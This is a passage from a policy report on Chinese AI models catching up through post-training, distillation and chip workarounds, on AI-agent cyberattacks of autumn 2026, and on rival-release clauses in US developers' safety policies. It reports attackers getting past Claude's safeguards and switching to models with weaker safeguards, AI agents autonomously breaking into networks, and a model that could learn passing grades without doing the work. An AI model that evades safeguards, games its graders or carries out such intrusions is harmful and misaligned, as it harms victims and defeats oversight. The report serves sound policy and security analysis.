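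A decision that lost a developer business would be more informative than either of the two decisions so far. By its own statement, Moonshot should refuse to publish a model that is better at hacking than every closed rival, even if publishing it would win many customers. No Chinese developer is known to have had such a model.

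## How Chinese developers caught up: training, distillation and chips

Withholding Claude Mythos Preview could slow a Chinese developer only if the developer needed something from Anthropic. Z.ai and Moonshot could have caught up by training models on their own or by distillation, which means training on the answers of models that anyone can pay to use. Published research also helped them. All of this requires chips, which the US government has tried to keep from China since 2022.

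### Two months of post-training

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and announced it 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2's weights. *GLM-5.3* credits every gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits in two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Scientific knowledge hardly changed, with both models answering about 91% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond.

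Z.ai used reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had for R1, but on much longer tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one in which the model was given a machine-learning engineer's working environment and had to find out why a training pipeline had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output was no worse. DeepSeek had compared 16 attempts at each problem before updating R1. When an attempt can take hours, waiting for the slowest one leaves expensive chips idle, so Z.ai trained on each attempt as it finished.

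Z.ai needed more practice tasks than its staff could write, so it had AI agents build many of them. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the model's work. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and used it only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. With an unreliable grader, the model would have learned to get passing grades without doing the work. Because agents can write the tasks, a developer can expand this kind of training by spending more on computing, without hiring many more experts.

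### Why programming skill carries over

Debugging and looking for security flaws both involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing what it will do in an unusual case, running it, and revising the guess. An attacker who finds a flaw then has to use it to take control of the program, which takes many small steps and many failed attempts. Training on long programming tasks teaches a model to keep going through those. Exploit development also suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

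KrASIA gives roughly this explanation for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai did not train as a dedicated security model. But Z.ai did add tasks that rewarded the model for finding flaws, so only part of its hacking ability was unexpected. Z.ai had not set out to double the model's score at building exploits.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence because it was much better than K3 at building exploits, even though Moonshot had removed security material from its training. To block this route, a government would have to restrict training in programming, and programming ability is one of the main things customers pay for.

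### How distillation works

A developer can also send a stronger model a large number of prompts, keep the best answers and train its own model to reproduce them. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, training reduces

L = −Σ log p(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*)

where p is the probability that the weaker model gives to each next token of the stronger model's answer. The loss is lowest when the weaker model would have written the same text. It gets no direct practice at anything the answers leave out.

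DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, it solved 72.6% of the problems from the AIME mathematics competition. After a long course of reinforcement learning instead, it solved 47.0%. Nobody objected to the distillation, because DeepSeek owned R1 and Alibaba had published the base model.

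Developers can train on a rival model's grades and reasoning as well as its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provides the reward for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which recreates some of what developers withhold when they hide a model's chain of thought.

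Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the Chinese companies bought access from resellers who run networks of fake accounts. According to Anthropic, one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

### The accusations

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Stated scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI, in a memo to a House committee | DeepSeek and others | "Ongoing efforts" over the past year |
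| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges; about 24,000 accounts in all |
| 23 April | White House | Chinese entities | Tens of thousands of proxy accounts |
| June | Anthropic, in a letter | Alibaba | The largest such campaign it knew of |
| 22 July | White House | Moonshot | "Large-scale" use of Fable to develop Kimi K3 |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges |
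| 30 September | OpenAI | Moonshot | "Wide-scale" |

*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported OpenAI's memo, and *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) described the letter about Alibaba. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, made both White House accusations. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* covers his April memo, and *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026) covers his July post. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a detailed account of the three agencies' advisory, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) covers the latest accusation.

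The Chinese government has answered the accusations more fully than the companies have. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), the commerce ministry said that the accusations lacked any evidence, that distillation was common everywhere, and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The last point is a weak defence, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows people to train other models on its outputs, while Anthropic's terms forbid this for its models.

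US officials accept legitimate distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios called it vital to open innovation and objected only to covert, large-scale copying.

### How much of this is proven

Chinese companies probably extracted a lot of text from American models. Anthropic traced accounts through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw nearly half the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. Other companies reported the same actors on their own platforms. But the underlying records are private, and researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of public evidence.

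The contribution of the copied text is much less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure it for Chinese AI as a whole. The dates suggest some limits for particular models. Fable 5 was on sale for about three days in June and 15 in July before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot could have collected plenty of answers in that time, but it could hardly have built a base model of 2.8 trillion parameters around them. If the charge is true, Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stage of K3's training. It could have used answers from older Claude models much earlier.

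The advisory's charge against DeepSeek has a similar problem. SecureWorld reports that the agencies linked the campaign to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and listed Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 among its targets. All three targets came out after R1's release in January 2025, so their answers could only have been used to train later versions. The agencies also listed older GPT-4 models, which could have contributed to the original R1.

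Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of secretly passing almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's users to Claude, mostly to Opus models, through 5,380 fake accounts. Each account averaged about 56 requests, few enough to look like an ordinary customer. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that Anthropic regards passing on these requests as part of the distillation. A company might also do this if it lacked the chips to answer the requests itself.

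The agencies advised US developers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. This might spoil the copied data, but SecureWorld points out that honest customers who use a model heavily may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too.

### Did filters keep exploits out of Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 was close to Fable 5 at ordinary work but scored less than half as high at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set copied from Claude would contain a lot of programming and very few exploits. If so, the filters kept Kimi K3's developer from copying the restricted skill while it copied everything else.

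Some of the evidence fits. Fable's filters flagged nearly every attempt at ExploitBench. Anthropic and the agencies say Moonshot mostly targeted programming, tool use, reasoning and mathematics, and the skills they name don't include exploit work.

However, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern. On Z.ai's page it beats Fable 5 at tasks that use many programs (76.2 to 74.7) and trails it by three points on Terminal Bench 2.1, but it scores only about half as high as the unfiltered Fable on ExploitBench. Anthropic may have limited Opus 4.8's hacking skills on purpose. If it didn't, a model can evidently become very good at programming before it becomes good at exploits, and K3's weak result needs no special explanation. Most of the Claude models that Moonshot could have copied were also poor at building exploits, so the filters had little to block. Opus 4.6, for example, completed none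 on ExploitBench.

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench a month after K3, but it is not a clear counterexample because distillation may have contributed. The agencies say Z.ai distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. In June, the security firm Graphistry had suspected that GLM-5.2 was a distilled model, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

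Still, copying those two models is a poor explanation for GLM-5.3's exploits, and Z.ai's reinforcement learning is a much better one. In CAISI's tests, both models scored only about 40% on ExploitBench even with their outer safeguards off, well below the score Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's generous scoring could account for much of that gap, but Anthropic's own test put GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of both. It would be odd for GLM-5.3 to surpass the models it allegedly copied, by imitation alone, at the very skill their filters hid. It was still no better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, so it had not surpassed both models at everything.

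The hypothesis may be true of Kimi K3, but the filters could not have delayed Moonshot for long, because it announced the much stronger K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. Copied answers may also have helped both companies indirectly by improving their models' programming, which filters on hacking requests do not prevent.

### Published methods and the cost of training

Chinese developers learn a lot from one another's papers. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv et al., 2026) describes how Z.ai cut the cost of training and running its models with sparse attention, a technique that DeepSeek had published. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, while a model with sparse attention makes detailed comparisons with only the most relevant. If it selects 2,000 of 100,000 earlier tokens, it does a fiftieth of the detailed comparisons, plus some lighter work to choose the 2,000. Z.ai also used separate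 chips to generate the model's attempts at tasks and to train on those attempts, so that neither group sits idle while the other finishes.

Chinese developers also save computation by using only part of a model for each token. GLM-5.3, for example, uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters. Moonshot also made K3 sparser, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* attributes the model's efficiency partly to this and partly to a form of attention that needs less computation. US developers cannot protect such methods by keeping their own work secret, because Chinese companies publish them.

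The best-known training cost is DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. The US agencies call this figure misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself said it also excludes earlier research and failed experiments. By DeepSeek's count, the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost a further $294,000, about a twentieth of the V3 figure. Companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then, and Z.ai lists no cost for GLM-5.3 on its page.

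Running costs are easier to compare. On a set of nine tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 costs $0.68 per task, Kimi K3 $0.84 and Anthropic's Opus 5 $2.34. These are the prices customers pay, and they don't show what a company spent on training.

### What US chip rules restrict

The Commerce Department has changed its limits on chip sales to China repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
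| October 2022 | Licences required for the best AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips, for China |
| October 2023 | A new limit on processing power stops sales of those too. Nvidia designs the much weaker H20 |
| January–May 2025 | The Biden administration announces caps on exports to most countries; the Trump administration withdraws them |
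| April–August 2025 | The government halts H20 sales, then allows them in return for 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Commerce begins to consider sales of the H200, a stronger chip, case by case |
| May 2026 | A memo reaffirms the ban on selling Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell, to Chinese companies |

The 2023 rule multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and requires a licence if the result is 4,800 or more. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,824. The H20 performs 148 trillion, which gives 2,368. The H20 therefore has about 15% of the H100's processing power, which makes it far less useful for training. But it reads its memory faster than the H100 does, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model, so for two years the rules restricted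 training much more than use.

### Which chips the Chinese models used

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, so exporters need a licence to sell it any controlled American technology. TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) states that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, but this is unconfirmed. Many companies run finished models on Huawei chips, but training one of this size is much harder. If the claim is true, it would be an important failure for the controls, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are later models of the same family and nearly the same size.

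According to Quartz (2026), Kratsios says that Moonshot acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Buying the servers would break US export controls, but renting time on someone else's is legally less clear because the controls may not cover remote use. The January 2025 caps, since withdrawn, would have limited how many such chips Thailand could import.

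The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that officials had been looking into shipments of chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, the Commerce Department has opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were at an early stage in July.

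### Have the chip controls failed?

The argument that Chinese developers have caught up rests on two points. DeepSeek came close to the best American models with fewer and weaker chips, and since then the lag of open-weight models in security work appears to have shrunk.

Anthropic replied in February that much of this progress came from distillation, which itself takes advanced chips when done on a large scale. That is only partly convincing. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model like GLM-5.3 on 10 billion copied tokens takes

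6 × 40 billion × 10 billion = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

One H100 running at 30% of its top speed would need about 94 days for that, and 256 of them would need less than nine hours, so a shortage of chips is no obstacle to simple imitation. The shortage matters much more for reinforcement learning. A model that attempts 10,000 long tasks ten times each, at 300,000 tokens per attempt, has to generate 30 billion tokens, and running its programs takes additional time. Building a new base model takes far more computing than that.

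A better defence of the controls is that the lag would have been even shorter without them. If the computing behind the best models grows by a factor *g* each year, a developer with 1/*k* as much, used equally well, falls behind by

lag in years = log *k* / log *g*

If computing grows fourfold a year, a developer with half as much as its rival is six months behind, and one with a quarter is a year behind. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months and attributes it partly to the American advantage in computing. Distillation and efficient methods can hide the effect of the controls, because they help a developer do more with the chips it has. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips, so the size of the effect remains a guess. An effect of zero would be surprising, though, because Chinese researchers complain of a shortage.

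The controls also limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve. An analyst in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* says running K3 well takes racks of Nvidia's latest chips at $4 million to $6 million each. Scientific American observes that publishing the weights gets around this limit, because K3 can spread far beyond Moonshot's computers. A company in Europe, or a criminal group renting servers there, can run the model on chips that Moonshot isn't allowed to buy. Chip controls may delay a dangerous open-weight model, but they do little to limit its use outside China once the weights are published.

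| Route | Restriction that could slow it | Main weakness of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own post-training | Chip controls | Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score without building a new base model |
| Distilling models on public sale | Account checks, bans, filters, deliberately worse answers, sanctions | Resellers hide the buyer, and copied programming skill helps with hacking |
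| Distilling restricted models | Vetted access | Rivals can reach a similar level without copying them |
| Published methods | Secrecy among US developers | Chinese developers publish their own |
| Training a new base model | Chip controls | Chips rented abroad, foreign subsidiaries and possibly Huawei's chips |
| Running the model for many users | Chip controls | Anyone outside China can run downloaded weights on unrestricted chips |

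## Cyberattacks after the downloadable releases

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it feared that attackers would use such a model to exploit flaws faster than maintainers could repair them. By the end of August 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Cyberattacks rose sharply that autumn, but their connection to the release is weaker than the timing suggests. Most of the attacks investigators have described relied on leaked passwords and badly configured services, and attackers favoured cheap models from DeepSeek.

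### The autumn figures

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency pointed to freely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission. In the year to 31 August the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks of all kinds, 80 of them nationally significant (*‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, ITPro, 2026). The same count for the months since then would show how large the rise has been.

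On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that uses AI models in cyberattacks, and said malicious use dated back to at least August, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). On 5 December it warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* adds that US officials suspect hackers linked to China of using ARTEX to get into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department. US agencies have not confirmed this, and China denies it.

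Japan has more detailed figures because companies there must report a breach of personal data within days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article, counts fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. El Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the average rose about fivefold, from 10 a day in September to 52 a day in October.

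However, one attack can produce many reports. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* describes a ransomware attack in early October that disabled a SoftBank subsidiary's cloud services for 495 companies and local authorities. If half of those customers each had to file a report, that attack would account for about 30% of the October total. A separate count by the Yomiuri newspaper and the security company Trend Micro shows a much smaller increase. It had passed 500 cases by early October, compared with 473 in all of 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks* (2026). At that pace, cases would rise by about 40% for the year, though the count stops just as the official one starts to climb steeply.

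### More flaws, and the race over PHP

The French technology site Clubic reported in November that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by the middle of that month, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. That share amounts to roughly 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The 2026 figure could still rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit the newest flaws.

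The autumn incident that came closest to what Anthropic had feared involved PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* explains that an attacker could in theory have taken control of a web server without a password. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

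Attackers therefore had a working exploit within five days of the fix, but website owners avoided a mass attack in that first week. Closed US models had helped find the flaws, so the race would have happened even if nobody had published a model's weights. A downloadable model could still have helped attackers turn the published fix into an exploit.

### Old weaknesses, faster attacks

ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one, names a target and sets a goal. The model divides the goal into smaller objectives that it can check, and "planner" and "worker" agents pursue them with ordinary security-testing tools (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, 2026). When one approach fails, the agents try another.

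This makes attacks quick. Microsoft saw one group go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). In another case, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for passwords to copying data out of a Microsoft cloud vault.

The attacks are also cheap. In October one operator used AI agents to attack ten websites that distribute iPhone apps unofficially. Over about two weeks, the agents processed 36 billion tokens for $700 to $1,500, or two to four cents per million, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). They stole more than 300 certificates for signing apps, but only three were usable, so each usable certificate cost about $230 to $500. Another operator set agents to steal cryptocurrency and earned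 nothing from 292 objectives and 400,791 messages. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) notes that these agents sometimes mistook a routine server reply for a successful theft.

The attackers used old methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the usual ways in as default or leaked passwords, configuration mistakes and weaknesses in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. At a Greek government body, attackers used authentication keys from a 2022 file that nobody seems to have changed since. Some attacks took more skill, such as one on a pharmaceutical company in which an agent combined two weaknesses to reach the cloud system and then worked its way up to an administrator's account. But ordinary good practice would have prevented almost everything the NCSC had seen.

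Project Glasswing's members used their head start to look for software flaws, but fixing those flaws does not stop attackers from using leaked passwords. The attackers also did not need Mythos Preview's unusual skill at building exploits. The wave of new exploits that Anthropic feared has not been seen. After three months, that is only weak reassurance, because a careful attacker with a new exploit is much harder to notice than a group that tries 151,000 wrong passwords, as one ARTEX user did.

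### Which models the attackers used

Investigators have identified the models in several attacks:

| When | Targets | Models | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed November 2025 | About 30 organisations worldwide | Claude | A small number of break-ins |
| December 2025–February 2026 | Nine Mexican government agencies | Claude and GPT-4.1 | Access to 400 million records |
| September–October 2026 | South Korean financial companies | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Data on about 67,000 people stolen |
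| 14–29 October 2026 | Ten unofficial iPhone app sites | DeepSeek and Kimi models | Three usable certificates |
| 17–28 October 2026 | Over 200 organisations in at least 14 countries | Mainly DeepSeek, with an unidentified commercial model | Attackers active inside nine |

The largest theft was carried out with US models, months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. In the Mexican case, Claude questioned some requests and asked for proof of authorisation, but the attacker eventually got past its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026). Such misuse is common. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans. Anthropic rated 33% of the attackers as medium risk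 or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six.

By the autumn, Chinese models were the usual choice, at least among ARTEX users. The security company Check Point accessed ten ARTEX control panels that their operators had left exposed, and found US models set up on only three. Safeguards triggered only on Anthropic's Opus 5.5. They worked on that model but hindered the operator very little, since the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The FBI attributed the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models to their ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents an attack as a security test.

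An attacker used GLM-5.3 in a real attack about a month after its release, but in a supporting role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker ran it, along with xAI's Grok 4.6, in Claude Code. Some headlines named Claude instead, including The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike said the attacker had asked Claude where to sell the stolen data, but Claude Code can run other companies' models, so another model may have answered.

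A model's price matters to hackers at least as much as its skill. As of August, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had not recorded any attacks using Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run, according to The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*.

### What investigators can't see

The comparison between US and Chinese models depends on which attacks come to light. Check Point found that every AI-run attack in its July report had surfaced through the attacker's mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victim's controls, according to Metro Libre's *Un solo ciberdelincuente hackea 9 agencias gubernamentales* (2026). No AI company can monitor a downloaded model that an attacker runs on a private machine. The ten exposed control panels belonged to careless operators, and careful ones may use different models.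 Many of the known attackers speak Chinese, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so they had reasons other than weak safeguards to choose a Chinese model.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicted in June that attackers would switch to private copies of open-weight models to avoid American companies' logs, and that an underground market would develop to serve them. The autumn's attackers did switch to Chinese models, but it isn't clear that they downloaded them. ARTEX can connect to hosted services, so some of its users may have been paying per request. If so, the problem in those cases was weak safeguards on the service more than the public availability of the weights.

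### Why the rise is hard to explain

The NCSC says the rise began in September, days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. But Japan's monthly figure had already passed 200 in July. TeamT5 said in August that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work.

ARTEX fits the timing better, because its developer published it in July and intrusions surged in October. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but people had already copied it. By late November, the security firm Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants. Free attack software existed before ARTEX, though. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes HexStrike, which connected AI models to more than 150 security tools and drew attention in 2025.

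ARTEX also needs a model capable of using it. In the summer, Palo Alto Networks uncovered a case in which a Chinese hacker had DeepSeek run attacks through another agent program. Every autonomous attempt failed, while the hacker's manual attacks succeeded three times, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). By October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was helping an attacker get into Korean banks through ARTEX. Better software, a better model or easier targets could explain the difference.

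Stolen access to AI models played some part as well. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon recorded a campaign in which attackers used stolen AI keys to run searches for more keys. Resellers may have contributed too, but Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) shows that their networks were well established by early September. Those networks could explain a sudden rise only if they had suddenly grown.

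The strongest closed models are a less likely cause. On 1 December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated network with no planted attack path, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a configuration mistake made the network easier to enter. The Astra models devised new techniques during the runs, so if attackers had been using them widely in the autumn, the NCSC should have seen more than familiar weaknesses being exploited.

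Each explanation predicts something different:

| Possible main cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's release | GLM-5.3 in a growing share of attacks from September, and more newly built exploits |
| ARTEX and similar software | More successful attacks even with older models |
| Better cheap models | More successful attacks even with older attack software |
| Resold or stolen access | A matching rise in attackers' requests in US companies' logs |
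| Stronger closed models | Unfamiliar techniques, and the newest models in those logs |

To test these predictions, investigators would need to publish the exact model used in each attack, where it ran and when the break-in began, and to count failed attempts as well as successes. Testers could separate the effect of the software from that of the model more directly by rebuilding several of the breached networks and attacking them, first using ARTEX with different models and then using different software with the same model. If ARTEX did as well with a DeepSeek model from the spring as with V4.1 Flash, newer models would not explain the rise.

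For now, the most likely explanation is that ARTEX arrived when cheap models had become good enough to run it. One of those models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has public weights, so open-weight development probably contributed. But keeping Mythos Preview's abilities scarce for longer would have prevented few of these attacks.

### Defenders with the same models

ARTEX's developer said the tool was only for authorised testing, and defenders can still use it, and the models that power it, to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Semgrep found GLM-5.2 better than Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 at detecting missing permission checks, according to Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Such flaws are much closer to those attackers exploited in the autumn than ExploitBench's browser flaws are. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the Korean banks' attacker used, did best in A Security's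 test of finding flaws in web applications.

There is less public evidence of defenders doing this than of attackers using the models, partly because companies have little reason to announce that they have repaired their own websites. The clearest example remains Z.ai's work with Chinese security teams.

Much of the NCSC's advice requires no AI, such as limiting how many requests an account can make and planting false credentials where no legitimate user would look. ARTEX's agents interact with almost everything they find, so they are likely to try these credentials, setting off an alarm and wasting effort. The NCSC warns that later tools may be harder to detect. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

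## Whether rival releases loosen US developers' own rules

A Chinese release can weaken an American restriction even if nobody misuses the Chinese model, because US developers may respond by relaxing their own rules. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all allowed for this in their safety policies. None of them appears to have relaxed a safeguard in 2026 because of a Chinese release, and OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in the months after GLM-5.3 came out.

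### OpenAI's clause on other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

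One clause in OpenAI's rules applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It could then lower its requirements, but only after rigorously confirming the release and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

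The last condition is easy to meet when the other model is open-weight. Anyone can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards, so almost any filter on a service that OpenAI controls would be more protective. The condition about overall risk is much harder to meet. GPT-5.6 Sol is much better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits, so removing Sol's filters would give attackers an ability they can't download. OpenAI could at most justify relaxing its filters for tasks that GLM-5.3 already does about as well, and it would be hard to build a filter that separated those tasks from slightly harder ones.

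OpenAI can also take rivals into account without making a special announcement. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". A Chinese release could therefore lower the standard for a particular model without OpenAI invoking the clause, and outsiders would learn of it only if OpenAI mentioned it in the reasoning it publishes with major models.

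This version of the framework dates from 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but the company had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

### Google DeepMind's vaguer wording

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has applied since 17 April 2026. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the policy, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This applies to measures against theft, since a thief has little reason to steal a model's weights if an equally good model is free to download. An internal body must still approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind releases a model widely.

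In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google DeepMind went further and wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar measures. It did not set out conditions like OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic changed its rules before any rival had forced it to. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026).

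In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since 8 July, Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

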